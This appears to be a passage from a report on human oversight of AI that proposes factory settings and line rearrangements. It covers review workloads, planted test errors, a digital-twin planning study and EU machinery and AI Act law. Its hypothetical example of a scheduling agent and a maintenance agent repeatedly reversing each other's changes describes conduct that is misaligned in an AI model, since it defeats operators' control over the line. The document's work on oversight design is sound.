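The operator now misses about one error every six shifts. At two minutes per proposal, reviewing takes 12 minutes instead of two hours, which leaves time to take a measurement when a proposal looks odd. About one in 12 of the remaining proposals is bad, instead of one in 100, so the operator has fewer dull stretches of approving every proposal.

Operators would also reject fewer correct proposals. If they rejected them at the same rate as the Siemens workers given only a score (6.5%), they would turn down about four a shift when reviewing all 60 proposals, but about one every three shifts when reviewing six.

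Reviewing six proposals catches more errors than reviewing all of them only if those six contain more than 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of the errors. Six proposals picked at random would contain 10% of the errors, and the operator would catch 9% overall. The software's confidence is a poor basis for choosing which proposals to review, because a model that has learned the wrong gain may assign high confidence to every bad proposal it makes. Fixed rules are better. For example, the process engineer could send the operator any proposal that involves a new material, a value near the edge of its range or a recently repaired machine.

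The plant can test its rules on proposals from the advisory period. If 20 of those proposals turned out to be bad, the rules should have flagged about 16 for review. Proposals that nobody reviews still need the range, step and cumulative limits described earlier, and every gauge offset still goes to a person.

### Making bad advice easier to catch

Fewer requests also suit the way people tend to check an AI's work. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests, and most began by trying to regrade every test by hand. Working out the right answer independently is a good way to review six proposals, but an operator who tried it with 60 would soon fall behind or give up.

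The Berlin experiments give reasonable support for planting test errors. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, students who met an early failure later checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not, and the difference lasted for the whole two-hour session. None of these experiments retested people a month later, so they don't show how often a plant should repeat the exercise.

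Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted bad proposals are less harmful than real failures if the factory blocks them from reaching the machine, tells crews in advance that it uses them and reveals each one straight afterwards. Too many could still teach operators to reject good advice, so the factory should track how often operators reject good proposals as well as how often they accept bad ones. It also takes time to collect enough results for a reliable estimate. If an operator catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If a whole crew catches 50 of 100, the range for the crew is roughly 40% to 60%.

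An independent measurement is more dependable than alertness. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* checked many things but missed the one check they needed. A plant can avoid this by naming the check in the procedure, such as measuring the steel block for a gauge offset or a cooled piece of strip for a change of width target. This works only if a quick measurement exists. The operator may have to wait for a laboratory test to learn whether overheating has weakened the plastic, and the software should stay inside its proven temperature range until then.

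Checking and correcting the AI's advice also have to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If accepting a proposal takes one tap and rejecting it means filling in six fields, operators will accept more bad proposals. The plant should also keep the steel block for checking the gauge next to it.

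It also helps to show the evidence before the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The extrusion line's screen could show the width, melt pressure and material, and have the operator choose whether to speed up, slow down or leave the haul-off alone before it shows the software's proposal. This takes time, however. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too. The method is therefore practical for six proposals a shift, but not for 60.

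## What changes when software rearranges a whole line?

A person can review six proposals a shift if each changes only one setting. But software can also propose moving an order to another machine or giving a robot a different job, and one such proposal may change dozens of settings on several machines.

Some factories are designed for such changes. Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, cite research on reconfigurable manufacturing that attributes a plant's flexibility to changes in its capacity, functions and structure. They note that people still have to interpret the situation, turn a request into settings, check the constraints and work out the consequences for other lines.

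### An order moves and a robot follows

Suppose the plant has a second extrusion line. At noon the gearbox on line 1 overheats, with 4,800 metres of window seal still to make before a lorry arrives at 10 p.m. The software proposes that line 2 take over. The crew needs two hours to move the die, flush out the old plastic and reheat the barrel. That leaves eight hours, exactly enough to finish the order at 10 metres a minute.

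Settings copied from one line may not suit another. Line 1 might have a temporary width target of 20.10 mm because its current lot of plastic shrinks more than usual. If the software copies that target to line 2, which is running ordinary plastic, about 7% of the strip will be too wide. The gauge reading will match the target, so the screen will look normal.

An operator can reverse a speed change in seconds, but undoing this move means returning the die to line 1, which takes another two hours. Line 2 loses four hours to the two changeovers, or 2,400 metres of production, and the order it was running at noon will be late regardless.

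The software moves the robot that packs strip at the end of line 1 to a position where it can serve line 2. Opening the guard on line 2 stops the haul-off but not the robot, because nobody has connected the guard to it. A worker who opens the guard to thread a new strip is safe from the haul-off but within reach of the moving arm. Each machine was safe before the move, and the danger comes from the new arrangement, so checking each machine's settings separately won't reveal it.

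The robot also needs a new program, which an AI agent might help to write. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a case study at AKE Technologies, a small automation firm, in which four developers solved programming tasks with and without AI. Their team lead judged the solutions by the company's standards. A robot programmer can judge whether the arm will pack the strip properly, but the safety engineer has to decide who may stand near the arm.

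### A catalogue instead of a range

Approving a range once works for single settings, but arrangements of a line don't form a range. If a barrel runs well at 185 °C and 195 °C, there is some reason to trust 190 °C, but two safe positions for a robot give little reason to trust a third.

There are also far too many arrangements to test. Ten orders can be divided between two lines and put in sequence in

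10! × 11 = 39,916,800

ways, before anyone considers the robot.

A plant could instead approve a catalogue of arrangements. Each entry would specify which products a line may make, with which die, where the robot stands and which guards stop it. The software could choose from the catalogue, at first only as advice, and anything new would go through change control. (A new arrangement may also count in law as a substantial modification, which the next section covers.)

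The changeovers need approval too. Six arrangements have 6 × 5 = 30 direct changeovers between them. If every changeover passes through one common state, with both lines stopped and the robot parked, the plant has to check only six ways into that state and six ways out.

### What factory agents read, propose and change

Much of the new software for coordinating factory work uses language-model agents. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manufacturing agent can read orders, machine states, material stocks and quality data, then propose a new schedule, a different use of the machines or new process settings. The agent may send a schedule to the production-management system or request an operation from a machine, but the request passes through the existing controls and interlocks. If an action needs authorisation, the system holds it until somebody's approval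 is on record.

Ren and colleagues rank AI agents on five levels, from assistants to systems that improve themselves, and place coordinating production across lines on the fourth. However, they describe manufacturing uses mostly as possibilities and find that current industrial applications are at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows.

The accounts of particular systems differ in how close they are to everyday use:

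| System | What it reads | What it proposes | What it can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotomate's maintenance agent | Vibration data and equipment manuals | A diagnosis and a repair job | Nothing yet in customers' maintenance systems | In use, by the company's account |
| Siemens electronics factory, Erlangen | Costs, orders, supplies and line setups | Plans for rush orders | Runs simulations in Siemens software | Described by a supplier |
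| NVIDIA's circuit-board example | Inspection alerts, images and process data | The cause of a defect and a remedy | Sends robots to carry boards to rework | Reference example, in early access |

The chief executive of Rotomate, a Finnish start-up, says in etn.fi's *Seuraava askel ennakoivassa kunnossapidossa on tekoälyinsinööri* that a person always confirms the final decision. The company hopes to automate ordering parts and creating work orders later, but has no short-term plans to let AI start physical maintenance.

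The other two rows come from a post by the chip maker NVIDIA (2026), published on 4 November. It presents a blueprint for a "factory manager agent" that directs more specialised agents. Developers connect the factory's data and tools and define which decisions an operator must review, so the blueprint leaves the central question of oversight to each plant. The circuit-board details come from an AI-generated summary on the same page. According to that summary, the agent for robot fleets was demonstrated with a simulator. NVIDIA also claims cost savings of "up to 20%" for the system at Erlangen, but a maximum is weak evidence of what a typical plant would save.

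Miljö & Utveckling's *AI-system kan göra industrin mer effektiv och hållbar* describes a system at Örebro University in Sweden that combines robots with digital twins (models of the equipment on which engineers can try changes first) and software agents that control scheduling, maintenance and energy use. In tests in robotic assembly cells, production time fell by about 24% and faults by more than 65%. The researchers still have to test the system on a larger scale.

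None of these accounts documents a language-model agent rearranging a working production line by itself. TechTarget also reports that industrial adoption is limited, citing an unnamed qualitative study. Its description of the study fits *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies. AI assistants were the most advanced tools in regular use at seven of the companies. Four others gave agents limited tasks, and one coordinated several agents.

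But those interviews were about how companies write software, and "production" there means regular use in a software team, not manufacturing. This makes the study indirect evidence about production lines. It may understate the difficulty, because programmers can test code before releasing it, and the companies that gave agents tasks still had people verify the results. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because they "do not have all the information". An agent planning a changeover has the same disadvantage if nobody has recorded that line 2's spare die is cracked.

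### Propose, verify, decide

Ko and Lin, of National Central University in Taiwan, built a system that gives the language model, the digital twin and the operator separate jobs.

In the first stage, an operator types a request in ordinary language. A language model running on a local server turns it into a structured record, which must include the operator's identity, the requested change, the reason for it and the lines concerned. The software then generates three candidate plans, which differ in some details but should all keep the lines, products and output targets the operator specified.

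In the second, each candidate runs in the digital twin. The software records whether the run finished, where the robots put each item and how many items each line handled per hour. It discards candidates that break a mandatory limit and ranks the rest by how well they meet the output target.

The system then shows the operator the best remaining candidate, what it would change, the results of the checks and the conditions under which it applies. The operator can accept it, revise the request or cancel. If every candidate fails, the system shows the reasons and prompts the operator to revise the request.

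Ko and Lin tested the system on four simulated lines, each with a robot arm sorting surgical instruments for a hospital. They ran 30 fixed test cases and played the operator themselves. Four of the cases show what the system could and couldn't do:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Line 1 should sort at least 90 instruments an hour | The simulation reached 91.6, and the system recommended the plan |
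| Every line should sort at least 120 an hour | All three candidates failed, and the system asked for a revised request |
| Sort everything except scissors first | The language model's version became "first come, first served", so the simulation tested the wrong plan |
| Set a target for line −2 | The system accepted a line that does not exist, until the test script cancelled the request |

Of the 28 cases that tested the whole workflow, 18 went as expected, including those in which the system correctly refused. The system blocked seven of eight invalid requests. Only three of ten requests for a new plan went through without manual correction.

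Translating the request was the weakest part. All 12 structured records that Ko and Lin checked had the right format, but 13 of 27 cases failed the check on meaning. In a separate comparison, three language models each processed the same request three times, and only two of the nine outputs kept its meaning. One model applied a target for line 1 to all four lines in all three runs. In a factory, that mistake would change the whole plant when the request was for only one line.

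The test provides almost no evidence about the human check. Only four cases reached the final review, and all four were sound, so the reviewers had no bad plans to catch. Ko and Lin did the reviewing themselves and acknowledge that they haven't measured how much work the system would create for real operators.

The full process took about ten minutes on average. That is fast enough to plan a changeover but slow for responding to a fault on a running line, which could make 100 metres of scrap in that time.

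### What a simulation can miss

The scissors request shows that a simulation can miss a mistranslated rule. The simulator reported no departures from the priority rule because it checked the plan against the mistranslated version. The system rejected the plan only because its output was too low. A faster plan would have reached the operator with a report showing no departures. Ko and Lin therefore recommend comparing the original request directly with the record and the simulated scenario. The approval screen should show the operator's own words next to the rule that the simulator used.

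A simulator's assumptions can also determine the result. This one's default settings allow one second for a person to reach a stopped line, three to clear the problem and one more to restart it. The plan for line 1 exceeded its target by 1.6 instruments an hour, which is just over a minute's work. The line would miss that target if an operator took about a minute longer than assumed to clear one stoppage each hour. The simulator also counts an instrument as correctly placed if it lands within 6 cm of its intended position. Ko and Lin add that damage to the instruments, the quality of sterilisation and the detection of tangled instruments need separate testing.

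Trying more plans makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a simulator wrongly passes 20% of bad plans, and that its errors on different plans are independent. If the software submits n bad plans, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

With three plans this is 49%, and with 20 it is 99%. Limiting the plans to three therefore protects the operator and saves time. The operator should also see how many plans failed before one passed.

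A digital twin fed by a faulty sensor starts from the wrong state. etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* describes a test at the Swedish research institute RISE, in which AI agents monitored a simulated timber kiln while its moisture sensor slowly drifted. None of the AI models identified the fault, and the timber was damaged without an alarm. The test covered one fault in one simulator, so it doesn't give a general failure rate, but the dirty width gauge is the same kind of fault. Running the plan again in the same twin would not reveal the fault. Ko and Lin warn that several checks can accept the same wrong evidence if they share a biased simulation, and they call for independent physical measurements.

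A simulation of two extruders and a robot won't show the danger to the worker at the guard unless it includes that worker. Before the crew first uses a new arrangement, the safety engineer should walk through it with the machines stopped, then test which guards stop which machines. The crew can then run it slowly and measure cooled strip from line 2. Simulation is still useful for rejecting plans that can't meet the deadline, so the crew doesn't move a die for nothing.

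### What the security agencies advise

CISA, Australia's ASD and other agencies write in joint guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. One reason is that a language model can invent a plausible but false reading or explanation.

In the guidance, "safety" means protection from physical harm. A language model may therefore suggest which line should take an order, but the safety engineer should decide whether the robot can work near line 2. A proposal that looks like scheduling may contain a safety decision, so the software should flag any plan that moves a robot, opens a walkway or changes where people work.

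The agencies also want owners to make clear who is accountable for decisions made with AI and to get senior management's commitment. They advise owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. For a plant with two extruders and a few orders a day, a planner with a spreadsheet may be enough. The CISA guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure, who don't normally include makers of window seals, but its advice on limiting access and failing safely would work for them too.

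It recommends sending data out of the control network so that the AI does not need permanent access to that network. On the extrusion lines, the plant could copy its production data to a separate server for the agent to read. The agent would reply with the number of an arrangement from the approved catalogue, and the control system would reject anything else. A mistranslated request could still result in the wrong arrangement, but only one from the catalogue.

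The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Reverting is harder when the AI has rearranged a line than when it has changed a setting. A PID controller can take over the haul-off speed at once, but the crew has to move the die back to line 1. The plant therefore needs points at which it can safely stop the changeover. If it has a second die, for example, the crew could leave line 1 assembled until line 2 has made 50 metres of good strip, so that production can return to line 1 if necessary.

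### When two agents want different things

A plant may have one agent for scheduling and another for maintenance. Ren and colleagues warn that agents with different goals and data can reach conflicting decisions, and they want conflicts resolved before any action that depends on those decisions. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a December industry conference in Beijing included a forum on how industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability.

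Suppose line 2 has taken over the order and is running at 10 metres a minute. The maintenance agent detects a vibrating bearing and slows the whole line to 9, which would leave the order 480 metres short at 10 p.m. The scheduling agent responds to the projected shortfall by restoring the speed. If they keep reversing each other's changes at equal intervals, the line averages 9.5 metres a minute. The order is then 240 metres short and the bearing has run faster than the maintenance agent's setting, even though both agents stayed within their permitted ranges.

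Engineers could combine the two aims in one score, but as with any reward function, somebody has to decide how much each aim counts. A person can also do things neither agent can, such as phoning the customer to ask whether 4,320 metres tonight would be enough.

Some suppliers offer an agent that supervises the others. TechTarget describes one from TheLoops, a company owned by the software maker IFS, that checks whether other agents follow their rules. TechTarget notes that people still have to decide which rules matter and how much authority each agent should have. In the bearing example, a supervisor agent might find that both agents had followed their rules.

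The plant should therefore give one person on each shift, such as the production manager on duty, authority over the arrangement of the whole line. All agents would send their proposals to that person, and none could rearrange the machines directly. Each proposal would include the number of the arrangement it was based on. If that person approves a change from arrangement 41 to 42, the system cancels every other proposal based on 41, and the agents must recalculate them.

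The delay from having one manager decide on every rearrangement is manageable because rearrangements are rare compared with changes to settings, and the controllers can keep correcting the width while the manager decides. The plant may eventually let the software make routine choices from the catalogue. The manager won't understand every machine but can consult the process engineer and maintenance staff. The safety engineer must be able to veto any plan that affects people's safety, and anyone on the floor must still be able to stop a machine.

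The manager also needs a deputy. At Flixborough, the works engineer's post was vacant when the staff fitted the temporary pipe. If neither the manager nor the deputy is available, the software should leave the machines in their current arrangement, even if that makes an order late.

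## What does the law require of machines that alter their own settings?

After the software moved the packing robot to line 2, a worker there could open a guard and be within reach of its arm. European machine-safety law deals mainly with dangers of this kind and leaves product defects such as narrow strip almost entirely to quality systems and contracts. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive governs new machines.

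The Regulation places most duties on the manufacturer, who must meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III before selling a machine or putting it into service. A company that builds a line for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The plant's existing extrusion lines don't have to meet the new requirements unless someone later makes a "substantial modification" to them. Separate workplace-safety laws cover how employers use machines, old or new.

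### Changes the machine has to prevent

The most relevant requirement is in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems. The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment.

This rule applies even when a human approves the change. If a higher speed limit with the guard open could injure someone, the machine must block the change, whether it comes from the software or from an operator who has read and agreed with the software's proposal.

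The European Union defines a hazard narrowly, as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A wrong gauge offset that spoils 300 kilometres of strip is therefore not a hazard, however much it costs the plant.

Section 1.2.3 allows closed-loop mode. Normally a machine may start, restart or significantly change its operating conditions only when a person deliberately operates a control. In automatic mode it may do all of these by itself, provided that no hazardous situation results. The width controller can therefore keep adjusting the haul-off speed without an operator's approval.

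Stricter rules apply to machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. If the packing robot were such a machine, and its maker had defined its movement space as only the area at the end of line 1, software that sent the arm to line 2 would take it outside that space.

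The Regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine can be corrected at all times so that it stays safe, but it doesn't specify how. Retraining a neural network can take hours, so a manufacturer would be wise to keep the previous approved version on the controller, ready to use.

### Stopping the machine and reaching inside

Most machines need at least one emergency stop, which must work in every operating mode (section 1.2.4.3). The stop command stays in force until somebody deliberately releases the device, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. A production agent therefore cannot lawfully cancel the command to make up lost time. The emergency stop is only a backup, so a manufacturer can't use it to justify leaving out a guard.

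When machines work together, their safety-related controls must cover the whole assembly coherently. Line 2 would fail this requirement because opening the guard stopped the haul-off but left the robot moving.

Section 1.2.5 requires the selected operating mode to override all others except the emergency stop. If an operator switches the haul-off to manual, the drive must stop responding to the AI's commands.

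The same section has detailed rules for running a machine with a guard open, as when a worker threads a new strip through the haul-off. Selecting this mode must do four things at once:

- It disables every other control mode, including the AI's.
- Dangerous parts move only while the worker keeps a control pressed.
- They move only in conditions of reduced risk, such as very low speed, and no linked sequence may create a new danger.
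- Nothing that happens at a sensor may set them moving. A strip that passes the laser gauge, for example, must not start the puller.

If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the manufacturer must make the work area safe in another way. The worker must also be able to control the moving parts from where he or she is adjusting them. These rules protect the worker because the AI can't raise the speed limit, and it can't control the haul-off while the guard is open.

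### Explanations and records

The Regulation also covers some of the human problems described earlier. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. Among other things, they must avoid a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. A design that needs someone to watch a nearly motionless display for eight hours would be hard to defend under this section.

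Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including what it will do and why. The operator who wrongly held the haul-off speed could have seen a message such as "Slowing to 9.9 because extruder output has fallen 1%." If the machine uses a neural network, the display can show which readings changed, but it is harder to explain why they led to the planned action.

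Section 1.1.9 requires protection against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration, authorised or not. The Regulation doesn't define "configuration". The term would naturally cover the speed limit for an open guard, but less naturally a haul-off setpoint that changes every minute.

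Section 1.2.1 also requires that the machine be able to log interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour and its safety system relies on software, it must also record data on the system's safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. Both records are solely for showing an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. A plant that wants to know why its software changed a setting therefore has to keep its own process log.

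### When a plant becomes the manufacturer

Changing a machine after its sale can make somebody else responsible for its conformity. Under Article 3(16), a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes it by physical or digital means after the machine has been sold or put into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
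4. The danger calls for new guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety controls, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose the plant adds an AI width controller to an old extrusion line. The line's manufacturer did not foresee this, but the controller only changes the speed within the drive's existing limits, and the guards work as before. The controller adds no new hazard, so the third condition is not met.

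Moving the robot to line 2, by contrast, is probably a substantial modification unless the manufacturer had planned for that position. The move creates a new hazard, and the remedy is to connect the guard on line 2 to the robot's safety controls. If a fixed fence were enough and the safety controls could stay as they were, the fourth condition would not be met. A purely digital change can also be a substantial modification, for instance if somebody raises the maximum speed in software so far that the haul-off's frame needs reinforcing.

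Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer and must assess the risks, prepare the technical documentation, declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies, and affix the CE marking to show this. They must keep the documents for at least ten years. If the risk assessment shows that the change affects only one machine in a line, these duties cover only that machine.

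The duties fall on a natural or legal person, so software can't become a manufacturer. If a scheduling agent rearranged the line by itself, the manufacturer would most likely be the company that gave it permission, though this isn't explicit in the Regulation.

A change that the manufacturer foresaw falls outside the definition because the manufacturer should already have dealt with its dangers. For a self-evolving machine, the risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from how the machine is intended to evolve. It must also cover dangers that arise when machines work together as a whole. If the robot's maker had assessed positions at both lines and specified the guards for each, moving the robot between them would need no second assessment. The catalogue of arrangements proposed in the previous section would work best if the maker or integrator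 assessed every entry before delivery.

Under the exemption, manufacturers must assess the dangers of every change their manuals permit. They could not do this for a manual that permits "any change the software may make" if the software can do almost anything. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to permit only a short, definite list of changes, while plants would prefer a long one.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

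The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", although the term helps determine which products need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check conformity. Annex I, Part A lists the machines and components that need this assessment, including safety components and embedded systems that ensure safety functions through machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. The manufacturer itself assesses machines that Annex I doesn't list, such as extruders.

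A camera recognises a hand near the haul-off and stops the rollers. If its maker trained the model once and froze it before installation, does the camera still have self-evolving behaviour?

On a narrow reading, the Regulation's requirements for evolving behaviour do not apply to a model that stays the same after the sale. Some of the wording supports this reading. The Regulation mentions a "learning phase", and the duty to assess an "intended evolution" makes most sense for behaviour that develops after the machine leaves the factory.

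On a broad reading, a frozen model's behaviour counts as self-evolving because it evolved during training. Annex I refers to machine learning approaches without requiring that the learning continue, and it includes behaviour that is only partially self-evolving. The reason for independent assessment arguably also applies to frozen models. One of the European Union's grounds for placing a category in Part A is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies, and freezing a neural network doesn't make its response to an unfamiliar glove easier to predict.

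The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better. Under it, though, a maker could retrain the camera's model every month and install each version frozen, and no version would count as evolving even though the machine's behaviour kept changing. The word "partially" may have been meant for such cases, but nothing in the Regulation confirms this.

Industry representatives say the meaning is unsettled, which makes it hard to choose a safety architecture, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. Industry has also asked to delay the assessments by notified bodies. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposes this, arguing that the Regulation lists AI safety functions as high-risk for good reason and that a delay would cause more uncertainty. The 2026 amendment described below changed neither the list nor the starting date.

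For most plants, the simplest way to avoid the question of notified bodies is to keep machine learning out of safety functions. If the haul-off's guard has a conventional interlock, for example, the plant doesn't have to decide what "self-evolving" means for that interlock. The rules on movement space and correction still apply to self-evolving control systems, whether or not they perform a safety function. Read literally, these rules might even cover the run-to-run controller, which updates one number after every run, though it would be strange to treat it as self-evolving.

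### What the AI Act still requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has its own category of high-risk AI and its own annexes, which are easy to confuse with those of the Machinery Regulation. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs independent assessment under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as evaluating workers.

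The EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. It changed the first route for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to high-risk systems under a Section B law.

Instead, the European Commission has to write the corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. The Commission therefore has to submit the act by early June 2028, or by early April to allow for an extension.

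The act was still pending in August 2026, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a Social Europe commentary that sets out the ETUC's position. The commentary describes a "two-year limbo" for AI safety in machinery and gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why.

The criticism is partly right. The AI Act's rules on subjects such as data quality and bias have no equivalent yet in the Machinery Regulation, and nobody knows how closely the Commission will copy them. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, likewise concludes that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, but Social Europe points out that a standard can't create a protection that the law lacks.

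However, the Omnibus did not remove any machinery protection that was already in force. The high-risk rules for AI in products had not yet started to apply, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for all such products. Machinery will fall behind other products, such as medical devices, only if the delegated act is late or weaker. The claim that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent obligations is also too strong, because the regulation requires some records. From January 2027, new forklifts with self-evolving safety software will have to record data on braking decisions, although this duty won't apply if the model is frozen and the narrow reading is correct.

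Three articles of the AI Act bear directly on human oversight:

| Article | What it requires | What reaches the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and users of AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it | Already applies to ordinary process software; no particular level of knowledge is guaranteed |
| 14, human oversight | The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, resist automation bias, override it and stop it | For machinery, through the delegated act |
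| 26, duties of users | The organisation using a high-risk system must assign competent people with authority to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers | Not on the list of articles that the delegated act has to reflect |

The last row matters most for this subject. The delegated act must carry over the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. A machine's maker will therefore probably have to build in the means of oversight. Article 26 is not on that list, so nothing in the transferred rules will oblige the factory to put a trained person in charge of oversight. Workplace-safety law may require training anyway, but it is less specific.

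Article 4 also has an odd gap. Its duty covers the software that chooses the haul-off speed but, read literally, not a high-risk AI safety component in machinery, because Article 4 is not among the provisions that still apply to such systems.

### Is the speed optimiser a safety component?

Most software that changes settings is meant to improve output or quality. The Omnibus confirms that AI used only for performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

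The exception could cover more software than its makers expect. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes draft guidance that the Commission issued in May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. Under the draft, an efficiency optimiser in a household gas appliance is a safety component, however its provider describes its purpose, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion.

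If an extruder makes PVC strip, an optimiser that sets its barrel temperature could also endanger people, because severe overheating releases hydrogen chloride, an irritating and corrosive gas. A separate cut-out that switches off the heaters regardless of the optimiser's commands would help the manufacturer argue that the optimiser's failure endangers nobody. Even without a cut-out, the optimiser would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, because high-risk status also depends on the product needing independent assessment, which an ordinary extruder doesn't. The manufacturer would still have to prevent the danger under section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, which applies whether or not the optimiser is high-risk.

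### When override logs become worker monitoring

The earlier sections recommend recording who overrides the software and testing how often each operator catches bad advice. These records could bring a plant under the AI Act by the second route. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and to make decisions on matters such as promotion or dismissal. The high-risk rules for this route apply from 2 December 2027, and moving machinery to Section B doesn't affect the route.

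A log is not an AI system, so a supervisor who reads last week's overrides and asks the crew about them is not using AI to evaluate anyone. A program that only counts how many planted errors an operator caught is probably too simple to qualify as AI. But if the supplier's software learns from the overrides and ranks operators by their estimated reliability, its purpose closely matches the Act's description.

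The rules depend on the system's intended purpose. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidance would apply them even if no one had used the system for that purpose. Having a manager make the final decision wouldn't exempt the system, since human involvement doesn't change what it is for. The draft also treats connected systems as a whole, so splitting the ranking into a harmless log and a separate scoring program wouldn't avoid the rules. A plant that itself turned a process log into an AI rating tool could take on the provider's duties.

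Under this route, Article 26 applies in full, and the employer must tell workers and their representatives before using the system. Override records are a poor basis for personnel decisions in any case, because they depend on honest reporting. The safety logs that the Machinery Regulation requires are even less suitable for rating people, since their only stated purpose is to show an authority that the machine complies.

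### The four settings under the law

The rules on machinery treat the extrusion line's settings very differently.

| Setting | Could a bad value injure someone? | What machine-safety law requires | What governs spoiled product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel temperature | At the extremes, through fumes or excess pressure | Software and operators must be unable to reach dangerous values | The validated range and the plant's quality system |
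| Line speed | Hardly, within the drive's limits and with the guards closed | No unexpected start, and nothing may prevent a stop | The control plan and the customer's contract |
| Width-gauge offset | No, if the gauge is used only to measure strip | Almost nothing | Calibration procedures and the contract |
| Speed limit with guard open | Yes | The control system must prevent any dangerous increase | Not applicable |

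Safety law does not always require the checks that good oversight needs. The Machinery Regulation would let the software change the gauge offset without human approval, although this was the setting that most needed an independent check. A plant could therefore comply fully with the Regulation and still produce large amounts of strip that is too narrow.

The result would be different if the haul-off also used the gauge's reading to detect whether a strip was present, and the machine used that signal to control whether the rollers could start. A wrong offset might then start the rollers while someone was threading a strip, and section 1.2.1 would apply. The legal status of a setting depends on everything that uses it, so the plant needs to check those uses before it lets software change the value.

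The finished product can be dangerous even when the machine is safe for the people around it. If the line made brake hose instead of window seals, a hose with too thin a wall could injure a driver years later. Rules on the product, such as those on vehicles or medicines, would have to cover that danger. The next section discusses liability for it.

### The United States and Japan

The United States has no federal equivalent of the CE marking for production machinery. Its workplace-safety agency, OSHA, mainly regulates employers. The general rule on machine guarding, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect workers from dangers such as rotating parts and points where rollers draw in material. A second rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, generally requires employers to cut off and lock the machine's energy supply before servicing that involves bypassing a guard or reaching into a danger zone. It exempts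 minor adjustments during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to the work, and if other measures protect the worker effectively.

Neither rule mentions software that learns. A US employer must keep the worker's hand out of the rollers whether a person or an AI chose the speed, but these rules do not require the machine's designer to block a dangerous change. The management-of-change rule partly fills that gap at plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals.

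Japan also puts most duties on the employer. Its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires the employer to stop a machine for cleaning, repair or adjustment if the work could endanger someone. If the work has to be done while the machine is running, the employer must instead cover the dangerous parts or take similar precautions (Article 107).

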